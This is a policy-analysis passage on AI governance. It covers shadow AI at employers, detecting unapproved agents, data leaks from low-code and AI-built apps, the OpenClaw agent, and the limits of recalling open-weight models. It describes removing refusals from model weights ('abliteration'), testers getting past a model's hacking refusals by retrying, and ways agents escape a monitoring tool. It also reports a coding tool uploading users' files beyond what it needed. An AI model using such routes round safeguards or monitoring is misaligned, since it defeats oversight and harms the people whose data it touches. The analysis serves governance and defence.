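Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which Malgieri and Pasquale discussed for its effect on users, also gave researchers a natural experiment, because it was sudden and nearby countries did nothing similar. The data protection authority imposed the block on April 1 over privacy concerns and lifted it in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

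Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT with the four after it. They subtracted the change among programmers in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy to remove effects common to all four countries.

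The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank. The initial gain likely occurred because ChatGPT had given many wrong answers about code, and beginners had lost time finding and fixing the errors.

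This is poor evidence about the harm a ban would do now, because AI has become far better at programming since 2023. The evidence was mixed even at the time. Other researchers used the same ban to compare 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal, and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. *A cautionary tale* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) reports that a separate working paper on the share prices of Italian companies found that the ban hurt firms' productivity and changed investors' behaviour. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they are weaker evidence about what employees did.

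A rule that requires permission should be judged more by whether people obey it than by its effect on productivity, but the Italian studies provide less evidence about obedience. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that people in Italy soon bypassed the ban to use ChatGPT. Rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant also remained available. Experienced programmers may therefore have kept up their output because they didn't need ChatGPT, used another tool or ignored the ban. The ban still put pressure on OpenAI, which had to answer the regulator to restore ChatGPT in Italy. A ban aimed at a provider can work this way even when many users get around it.

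An employer's ban targets users directly. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals about generative AI. Eight worked for companies that prohibited it, and five of the eight admitted using it secretly. One interviewee, who sometimes managed other employees, had knowingly overlooked such use and expected to do so again.

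Five out of eight is too small a sample to estimate how often people break bans, and this group needs the tools more than most. AI can describe a diagram or search a log file for someone who would otherwise have to ask a sighted colleague. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason about a ban. Some participants weighed the risk to their jobs if they broke the rule against the risk of falling behind colleagues if they obeyed it. Employees without a disability face a weaker version of the same choice, particularly when their colleagues use AI.

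In the Australian interviews, the only organisation that had seen no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, before staff got used to them. But it could see only its own systems, so staff may have used AI elsewhere. Leaders at other organisations worried that a strict ban would move AI use onto personal devices, where they couldn't monitor it or discuss it with staff. Every organisation blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice. Staff probably found this ban easier to accept because it left them plenty of other chatbots.

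Several of these organisations offered an approved tool first and restricted public ones afterwards. BlackFog's survey offers some support for this order, since 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the employer provided no approved option. Leaders told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that approved tools reduced shadow use without ending it, but the leaders were giving their impressions and had not measured use before and after.

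### Finding unapproved systems

If staff won't ask for permission, an employer has to find out what they are using. It can look for chatbot use by monitoring data leaving the company. One Australian organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and an employer with that many alerts also has to decide which ones to investigate first.

AI agents are harder to find. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, and carries them out with tools. It often works directly on an employee's computer, with all of the employee's permissions. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows computers for agents every hour without reading prompts or documents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block the agent.

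Canale and Soulis sort agents and related software into nine classes, from commercial coding assistants to home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. They also list six kinds of evidence an agent can leave: the program's identity, its current activity, its network connections, installation records, settings and traces of past use. On the test computer, the commercial agent Claude Code left all six. A home-made agent left only two, its connection to an AI service and the commands it was running.

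Activity alone can't identify an agent, because ordinary software may do the same things. Canale and Soulis call an agent and an ordinary program that act alike "behavioural twins". For example, one script might query an AI model for instructions and run the resulting commands, while another fetches data from a software library and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only the pattern of activity must flag both or neither, so Agent Detector also checks whether the program connects to a known AI service.

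The test used 12 artificial agents, three AI components that were not full agents, and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins of agents. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one computer. The table gives the majority result for each method when it ran with an ordinary user's permissions.

| Method | Agents found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
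| Activity of common scripting programs | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Activity of any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It missed two of the 12 agents in two of the five runs, and with administrator permissions it missed one of them every time. Canale and Soulis also corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results, so the test helped to shape the detector. It flagged none of the nine harmless programs, but with so few programs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in three.

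The test also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when it was easiest to identify. In a separate experiment, an agent that connected to its AI service only part of the time showed up in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. If such an agent ran for eight hours and each hourly scan had an independent 15-in-40 chance of finding it, the eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it. On the same computer, a script that runs for five seconds once a day would coincide with an hourly scan only once in 720 days on average, so detection could take about two years.

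Other agents may go undetected. The detector could not detect agents inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running within the real one) or recognise those that reached a model through an unfamiliar intermediary. It also can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, although outsiders may find some of these if their owners leave them exposed on the internet. Better detection also means closer surveillance. An hourly record of the AI tools someone uses shows when that person works with them, and French law requires larger employers to consult staff representatives before introducing such monitoring.

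The Australian leaders reported no shadow agents. That is weak evidence that none existed, because the monitoring they described mostly tracked visits to AI websites and data leaving the organisation, and could easily miss a home-made agent. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that sampled nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that about half of developers had installed at least one connector that gives agents access to tools. But programmers are probably the heaviest users, and some of those connectors may have had approval.

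Slow detection would matter more if agents began to build other agents. Canale and Soulis model this with the equation

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

where X is the number of unapproved tools and δ is the share that the organisation retires each month. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each of them creates ρ new tools a month. A share φ of the existing tools are agents themselves, and each of those creates σ more without anyone asking. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even when no more employees join in.

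In one of Canale and Soulis's illustrations, σφ is 0.10 and the retirement rate, δ, is 0.05, so the existing stock of unapproved tools grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. Raising δ to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but with ρ at 0.5 the organisation still ends up with ten unapproved tools per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model behaves and know of no measurement of σ. Poor detection keeps δ low because an organisation can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

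### What happens after discovery

Organisations don't always remove a shadow system when they find one. Canale and Soulis cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems at German and Swiss organisations after the IT department or senior managers learned of them. The researchers gathered the cases through interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and looked for combinations of circumstances that led to the same outcome.

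| Outcome | Systems | Usual circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped without a replacement | 4 | Small, faulty system doing an unimportant task |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Small, faulty system doing a task the organisation needed |
| Taken over by the IT department | 4 | Large, sound system doing an important task, with strict IT policies |
| Kept by the business unit, now openly | 8 | Sound system doing an important task, with relaxed IT policies |

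The organisations ended 15 of the 27 systems and kept 12. The ones they ended usually relied on technology that was out of date or fitted badly with other systems, and also depended on a particular person or supplier. For example, a recycling company had computers in its trucks that ran on an ageing platform, and the software supplier went bankrupt. The company stopped using the system and put off buying another.

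Trust affected how the replacement of a shadow system went at one IT services company. An employee had built a planning database that nobody else could maintain, and its unreliable data had led to planning failures. The company didn't punish the employee, who helped build the replacement and contributed knowledge that the IT department lacked. Employees who expect this treatment have less reason to hide what they have built. An amnesty for people who report their own systems is based on the same idea.

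The organisations ended 13 of the 19 smaller systems but only two of the eight large ones. Other software and daily routines had often come to depend on the large systems, so removing them would have been disruptive. This is Collingridge's dilemma inside a company, where a system may have become too useful to remove by the time managers notice it.

The researchers could study only systems that people were willing to discuss, and they asked for cases that the interviewees considered critical or revealing. The study therefore shows which outcomes are possible and what tends to lead to them, but not how common each one is. Most cases rest on one person's account. All of the systems also predate generative AI, and a department's customer database is harder to replace than a chatbot subscription.

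After discovering many systems, an organisation has to decide which to examine first. Fürstenau and Rothe suggest mapping how data flows between applications and measuring how central each one is. The simplest measure counts an application's direct connections. Another, called betweenness, is the share of shortest routes between other applications that pass through a given one. Suppose a company has two groups of five applications, linked only by one spreadsheet. The spreadsheet connects directly to only two applications, but it lies on the shortest route between 25 of the 45 pairs of applications, or 56%. If it failed, the two groups could no longer exchange data.

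### How far the lessons extend

Employers can monitor work computers, which they often own, and can dismiss people who break their rules, yet a large share of staff still use AI without approval. Most regulators lack these advantages, so a regulator that required permission for every workplace use of AI would probably miss many uses, especially at small organisations. Legal penalties might improve compliance, since breaking a company policy often has no consequences. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of employees expected their employer to overlook unapproved tools as long as the work got done on time.

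Shadow IT is weak evidence that frontier developers would disobey a licensing law. An employee can start using a chatbot in a minute, for free and without anyone noticing, but the few companies that train frontier models would struggle to hide a large training run.

Internal deployment of AI resembles shadow IT. Once a developer has trained a model, its engineers can use it at almost no extra cost, competition gives them a reason not to wait, and outsiders may not notice. If a law required permission for internal use, a regulator would need some way to see which models the company was using, much as an employer needs to see what is running on its staff's computers.

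The harms in these studies were mostly limited. The Australian organisations reported leaks of engineering drawings, commercial information and, in at least one case, personal data. Their leaders generally called the incidents minor, though Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that repeated minor incidents can make risky behaviour seem normal. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI. Companies can't take back a leaked document, but most can survive losses of that size and tighten their controls afterwards.

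None of this helps much in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If one organisation in 100 suffered a disaster from shadow AI, a random sample of 27 would still have a 76% chance of including none.

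## What do low-code platforms and self-hosted agents show about defaults?

Much shadow AI consists of chatbots and other tools from outside companies. But staff can also build their own applications on low-code platforms, which let non-programmers combine ready-made parts such as forms, tables and sign-in pages. An HR officer can turn a spreadsheet of job applicants into a website in an afternoon. With AI coding services, the user only has to describe the application in ordinary words, which programmers call vibe coding.

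The AI coding service Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). A security team can't keep up with that pace. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI had written almost entirely, and half of these took about eight days or less from the first saved change to the last. If a security review takes two weeks, most of these applications would spend longer in review than in development.

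Companies that can't review every application can use controls that take less work. They can keep an inventory of applications and their owners, so they know whom to call about a fault. They can give staff one environment for experiments and another for applications with real users, and check an application only when it moves between them. They can also limit data connections, so an application that reads payroll records can't send anything to a personal email account. Full review is then necessary only above a risk threshold, for example when an application holds personal data or faces the public.

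Separate environments and connection limits protect even applications that nobody has examined. A risk threshold sends the right applications to reviewers, who still have to recognise the danger. In 2021, reviewers of applications built on Microsoft's low-code service missed a fault that had exposed millions of records.

### The Power Apps leak

Organisations use Microsoft Power Apps to build applications on data that Microsoft hosts. One type, the portal, is a public website where someone might book a vaccination. A portal has to publish some data, such as clinic addresses, and hide other data, such as the names of people with appointments.

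Portals showed data in lists, and owners could switch on a feed that let other software read a list. Microsoft's default permissions blocked anonymous visitors from the underlying data, but lists ignored those permissions unless the owner turned on a second setting, which was off by default. An owner who switched on the feed and overlooked the second setting published the whole list. UpGuard, the security company that found the leak, reports in *By Design* (2021) that Microsoft's documentation warned about this.

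An UpGuard analyst came across the first exposed portal on May 24, 2021, and its owner secured the data after a warning. UpGuard then searched for others and found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. On June 24 it reported the problem to Microsoft, hoping the company would check every portal and alert the owners. Microsoft closed the case five days later, saying the behaviour was "by design".

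UpGuard therefore contacted the owners itself and eventually notified 47 organisations. American Airlines, Indiana and Maryland's health department secured their data within five days of a message on July 2. New York City's transit authority took two weeks, because UpGuard's first message went to a complaints form and several others went astray. Microsoft itself exposed 332,000 records about people on its payroll through an old portal, nine months after it had moved to a newer version.

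The portals held 38 million records in total, but not necessarily on 38 million people. Indiana's two main lists, for example, contained about 1.09 million records on 749,618 people. Exposure also doesn't prove theft, and Microsoft's access logs showed that only UpGuard had taken Indiana's data.

Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the fault. Forrester's *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak* attributes most of the faulty portals, and possibly all of them, to IT teams rather than inexperienced staff. The security reviews looked at one portal at a time, but hundreds of portals shared the fault, and UpGuard recognised its scale only by searching the whole platform.

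Microsoft later warned government customers, released a tool that finds lists open to anonymous visitors, and turned the permissions on by default for new portals. A company representative said that only a small subset of customers had set up portals this way and that Microsoft's main design tool already had strong privacy settings, according to Jercich's *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*.

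Microsoft's one change to the default protected every future owner who would otherwise have overlooked the setting. Nobody has published a count of the leaks this prevented, though UpGuard expected it to reduce the risk greatly. The new default did not secure existing portals, whose owners had to use the checking tool or respond to a warning. Microsoft could perhaps have locked every list at once, but some were public on purpose, and vaccination sites might have stopped showing their clinics.

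A safe default also can't stop an owner from choosing an unsafe setting. Microsoft later renamed the product Power Pages. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a supplier to Britain's National Health Service that used it and exposed details of more than 1.1 million NHS employees. The Alliance attributes such leaks to insecure custom code and to owners who misunderstood the access controls and gave anonymous visitors too many permissions.

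### Faults in applications that AI builds

AI coding services have repeated the Power Apps problem. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The sites' databases lacked adequate rules about who could read which rows, so strangers could access users' data without signing in.

To find out how common such faults are, Deng and colleagues randomly chose 200 of the 984 live web applications in their collection. Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application. After merging duplicate reports, the team had another agent test each suspected fault harmlessly on the live site, and two of the researchers checked those that remained. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of them of high or critical severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability.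 The most common kind let people see or do things without permission.

The study has no comparable group of human-written applications, so it doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. It also covers only public code made with Lovable or the coding agent Claude Code, and a company's private tools may be more or less secure.

The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time per application. If a tenth of Lovable's 100,000 daily applications go live, the company could audit them all with about 270 copies of the system running around the clock. Human checking would be much harder to provide, because the two researchers had to examine 1,287 suspected faults in 200 applications, and at that rate a platform's staff would face more than 60,000 a day. But 92% of the suspected faults turned out to be real, so a platform could reasonably warn owners without checking each one by hand.

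A platform can also change the instructions it gives the AI. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had an AI assistant build six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. The plain versions had 51 confirmed faults in total. The versions with security requirements had 24, none of high or critical severity. The test was small, with only one attempt at each version, but adding the requirements reduced the number of faults in all six applications. If the requirements made no difference, the probability of that result would be at most 1 in 64.

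A service could add such requirements to every request, so its users would not need to know anything about security. Deng and colleagues also found that better instructions and a security-hardened agent reduced faults without eliminating them. Lovable has a scanner that looks for faults and can repair them automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025).

### Who can open the application?

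An application's faults do less damage if strangers can't open it. In November 2026 the security company Claroc found 37,571 applications online that people had built with the AI assistant Grok. Of these, 35,578 (95%) opened without a sign-in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). When Claroc published an application from a paid Grok account, the default was "Anyone with the link", while the default in ChatGPT's equivalent service was "Only me".

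The 95% figure is too high as a measure of harm, because most of the open applications were games, calculators and landing pages that their creators may have been happy to share. About one in ten contained internal or personal information. Claroc rated the contents of about 2% as high or critical in severity, and the exposed material included a briefing on an intensive care patient. Claroc did not compare accounts with different defaults, so its study can't show how many creators would have kept a private setting.

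A sign-in page does not always protect an app's data. Claroc asked Grok to build a customer list for a four-person sales team, using invented data. Grok added a sign-in page, but an uninvited account could still read, edit and delete the records.

RedAccess, another security company, reported a lower rate of exposure in May 2026. It found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). PPC Land, drawing on a WIRED report, describes the 5,000 as applications with essentially no security and says close to 2,000 of them appeared to expose private data. Either figure is far below the 91% that Deng and colleagues found, because they counted any flaw an attacker could exploit, while RedAccess looked only for data that was already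 exposed.

The platforms' replies resembled Microsoft's first response in 2021. Replit's chief executive said publicly that people should expect public applications to be accessible and that owners could change the setting with a click. Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, removed 24 applications built by its own staff and staff of the social network X, but did not remove other users' applications. Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026) reports that SpaceXSI employees' accounts already defaulted to "Only you". By November 12, news reports had not established that the company had changed the default for everyone.

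A private default would protect only new applications. SpaceXSI opened the service to all users on August 19, and Claroc published its findings 83 days later, so people had been publishing roughly 430 open applications a day. If one in ten held internal or personal information, a private default could prevent at most about 43 exposures a day, and about 3,600 existing applications with such information would stay open until the company or their creators closed them.

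Meta acted more drastically in October 2026, turning off sharing in its Muse agent for everyone after a researcher showed that outsiders could discover the addresses of some shared items. In 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a feature for sharing ChatGPT conversations after some of them appeared in Google's search results, according to eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google*. Switching off a feature also affects people who were using it safely, but it works at once and doesn't depend on thousands of owners reading a warning.

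### OpenClaw, an agent without a central operator

Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXSI could do these things because they controlled the servers the applications ran on. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers or rented servers. It connects to its owner's email, calendar and other accounts and acts on the owner's behalf. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of installations visible from the internet grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in January 2026.

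OpenClaw's default was safer than Power Apps' because the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. Its documentation recommended a protected connection for remote use. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the exposure to cloud installations, configuration mistakes and deliberate choices by owners. Most installations Censys found also required an access token, so strangers could see that they existed but couldn't necessarily use them.

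Several groups tried to count the exposed installations. Censys searched for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages. SecurityScorecard, another security company, published totals that grew as it kept scanning. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported some of those totals. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) later searched Censys's data using a wider set of identifying clues. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks also ran a search during an interview, according to Claw Times.

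| Date in 2026 | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Installations with a recognisable page title | Censys |
| February 9 | 28,663 | Internet addresses | SiliconANGLE |
| February | 40,214 | Installations at those 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | 135,000 | Installations | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Installations | Claw Times |
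| March 31 | 63,070 | Installations confirmed as live | CyberDesserts |

OpenClaw's rapid spread explains only part of the difference. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses because one address can host several installations. Its count rose to 135,000 within the same month, which may partly reflect more scanning. Searching by page title also misses any installation whose title has changed, and the project changed its name twice in its first weeks.

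CyberDesserts compared the 135,000 installations counted in February with the 63,070 counted at the end of March and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53%. That conclusion is weak because the two figures come from different companies' scanners. Even within Censys's data, Maor found about eight times as many installations as CyberDesserts did at around the same time. Censys's January figure, from a narrower search, was only a third of the March figure. Many owners probably took their agents off the public internet after the warnings, but nobody has consistent counts over time to show how many.

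Even if exposure really fell, owners may not have repaired the software, because they can hide an installation from scanners without changing its permissions or fixing its faults. Techzine reports that attackers could exploit one serious flaw even when OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. The project had fixed that flaw and two others by January 29, but most installations researchers found afterwards were running older versions.

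OpenClaw had no central off switch and no way to update every installation, so each owner had to install each fix, which was a lot to ask. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, or about six a day. People filed 150 of them in the second half of February, while the developers were still adding fixes for the previous batch.

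Governments and companies tried to limit the damage. On March 11, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw on office devices at state-run enterprises and government agencies, and bank employees had to declare existing installations. Nvidia built a security layer for businesses that confines the agent and controls its network access. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products on OpenClaw.

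Cloud providers could have done more than most. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half of the installations that CyberDesserts counted. A provider can't update a customer's software or do anything about an agent on somebody's laptop, but it can usually identify the customer behind a server, send a warning and, in an emergency, disconnect the server.

OpenClaw's developers could still improve later versions. An outside audit found 24 vulnerabilities, and the developers fixed every one they could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Version 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox for running untrusted code in a confined space, but the developers left it off by default, as ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) notes. The owners who most needed the sandbox were probably the least likely to turn it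 on.

Correction after deployment can therefore work on a large scale if someone can change the default to prevent new faults and update every copy to repair old ones. OpenClaw's developers could change the default but could not update every copy, and the developer of a downloadable AI model is in much the same position once people have copied its weights. Microsoft and SpaceXSI could do both, but they also had to accept that the problem was theirs to fix. Outsiders found the leaks in both cases, and Microsoft at first declined to act.

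### The case against central control

The access that lets a company repair every copy of its software also lets it damage them all. Many Power Apps owners made the same mistake because Microsoft had given them all the same default. A hostile employee or an intruder with that access could do much worse, and a government could order the company to cut off people the government disliked.

In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok's coding tool, which is separate from the application builder, was uploading whole collections of users' code to storage run by the company that develops Grok. The uploads appeared to include far more than the tool needed, potentially with passwords and proprietary code, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). One user reported that the tool had also taken a password database, personal photos and documents.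 Willison (2026) shows from the company's own statement that it had kept many users' data by default during early testing. The company then switched off the uploads for everyone and promised to delete the data. It could both cause the problem and end it quickly because it controlled the default for all users.

Central control also makes customers depend on the operator for information. Indiana had to get access logs from Microsoft to find out who had read its exposed data in 2021. UpGuard recommended giving customers better access to such logs, which would let them check what had happened without weakening the operator's ability to fix faults.

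Self-hosting protects people from an operator that spies on them or cuts them off, but it doesn't remove the single point of failure. Every unmodified copy of an OpenClaw version has the same flaws, so an attacker who learns to exploit one flaw can try the same method on every copy. The owners then have to make thousands of separate repairs.

An operator can leave some of its power with customers by letting them override its defaults. After the Power Apps leak, for example, Microsoft turned the permissions on by default in new portals while still letting owners publish lists. However, some owners will publish the wrong list, as the NHS supplier did.

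## What do open-weight models do to approval and recall?

OpenClaw's developers couldn't update copies on other people's computers, but most owners had some reason to install a fix, unlike someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it.

A closed model is much easier to stop than an open-weight one, because no company can switch off a model people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

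### What the developer gives up

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, screen requests with separate filtering programs, or withdraw the model.

Developers can build one safeguard into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply, or use "abliteration", which finds the pattern inside the model associated with refusing and removes it. AISI's testers didn't need either method with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused their hacking tasks, and they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

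Open-weight models also make misuse harder to detect. The developer of a closed model may notice a customer using it to probe hospital networks before any hospital does. With an open-weight model, someone usually has to notice the attack and then work out which model the attacker used, and even then nobody can switch off the attacker's copy.

Deleting a model's original download page doesn't take the model out of circulation. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Other people uploaded copies, and anyone who already had the files could keep using them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the most downloaded models among those uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4% of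 downloads, and another came fifth, with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than the top model, DeepSeek-R1.

### How far do the copies spread?

Many people modify a model before passing it on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used uploaders' labels to link each modified model to its parent. Uploaders had fine-tuned the parent, compressed it to need less memory, or merged it with another model.

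The links form family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 known descendants over several generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those 18. If IBM had found a dangerous fault and warned everyone who had modified its model directly, it would have missed most of the people responsible for later versions. The full tree may be larger, because the count includes only models whose uploaders named the parent.

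Conditions on a model's use can also disappear as people modify and re-release it. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to descendant, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Documentation tended to get shorter, and a third of all models had none. A regulator could approve a model on condition that nobody uses it for medical advice, but someone who downloads a distant descendant may never see that condition.

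Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce the effect of automated software, they counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models uploaded in the final year, a community group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Regulators who deal only with the original developers would miss some of the main distributors.

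*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the most prominent open language models. By March 2026 these had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family. American models accounted for 723 million and European models for 163 million. A US rule that required approval only for American developers' models would cover about 35% of these downloads.

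The two download totals look similar but measure different things. Lambert and Brand covered only language models and counted every request for a model's files, including repeat requests from the same user. Neither total shows how many people use a model. One popular program for running models automatically downloads a small, old model whenever its developers test their code. But a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some people use other websites, such as China's ModelScope.

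Download counts are also a poor measure of danger. About three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open models. The counts don't measure how people use a model, and a single download may be enough for a catastrophic attack.

### How long do open models take to catch up?

Keeping a dangerous closed model off the market helps only until someone releases an equally capable open model. To estimate how long that takes, several groups have looked at the age of the closed models that the best open models can match.

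The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In October 2025, it found that leading open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed models. By May 2026, it put the average delay since January at four months.

Two governments have tested the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills such as finding and exploiting security flaws. By then, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open model on that measure.

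| Tester | Date | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated computer networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks. In 2025, AISI measured delays of six to ten months, so by its own tests the cyber gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again,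 because Epoch used different tests and a different model.

The largest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from tests with private questions. One way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 matched several of OpenAI o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Across 17 sets of tests in 2026, this method gives a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private.

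Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On a public test of software engineering, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, they scored 42% and 61%. But the gap on private tests may be exaggerated, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Open models probably lag closed ones in general ability by four to ten months, with the higher figures more relevant to unfamiliar work.

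All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models, not when an open model will match today's best closed one. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

A model that matches the frontier may still be too large for most people to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte each, about ten times the memory of the best gaming graphics cards. People who want to run such a model usually need to rent servers, which gives cloud providers some chance of noticing misuse. That advantage doesn't last long, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with frontier models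 within a year or less.

### What does holding back a closed model buy?

The earlier calculation of harm prevented by approval assumed that refusing a harmful system would stop its harm for a whole year. If an open model with the same fault appears after four months and everyone switches to it, approval with 50% coverage and an 80% catch rate prevents only 0.4 × 120 = 48 units of harm, not 146. Later correction also prevents 0.8 × 60 = 48 units, because detection and repair still take the first 60 days. It therefore loses the large advantage it had over approval across a full year. Neither approach prevents the irreversible harm the open model can do once it arrives.

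Those four months are valuable if people use them to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", when governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued for reducing the harm a capability does after it spreads, because restricting its spread gets harder as more developers can build it.

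Toner's argument depends on the distinction between controlling the most advanced AI and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it and a government can watch them. But once a model has an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A rule meant to keep that ability from terrorists forever would have to cover more and more people with cheaper and cheaper computers. Toner thinks such a rule would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom.

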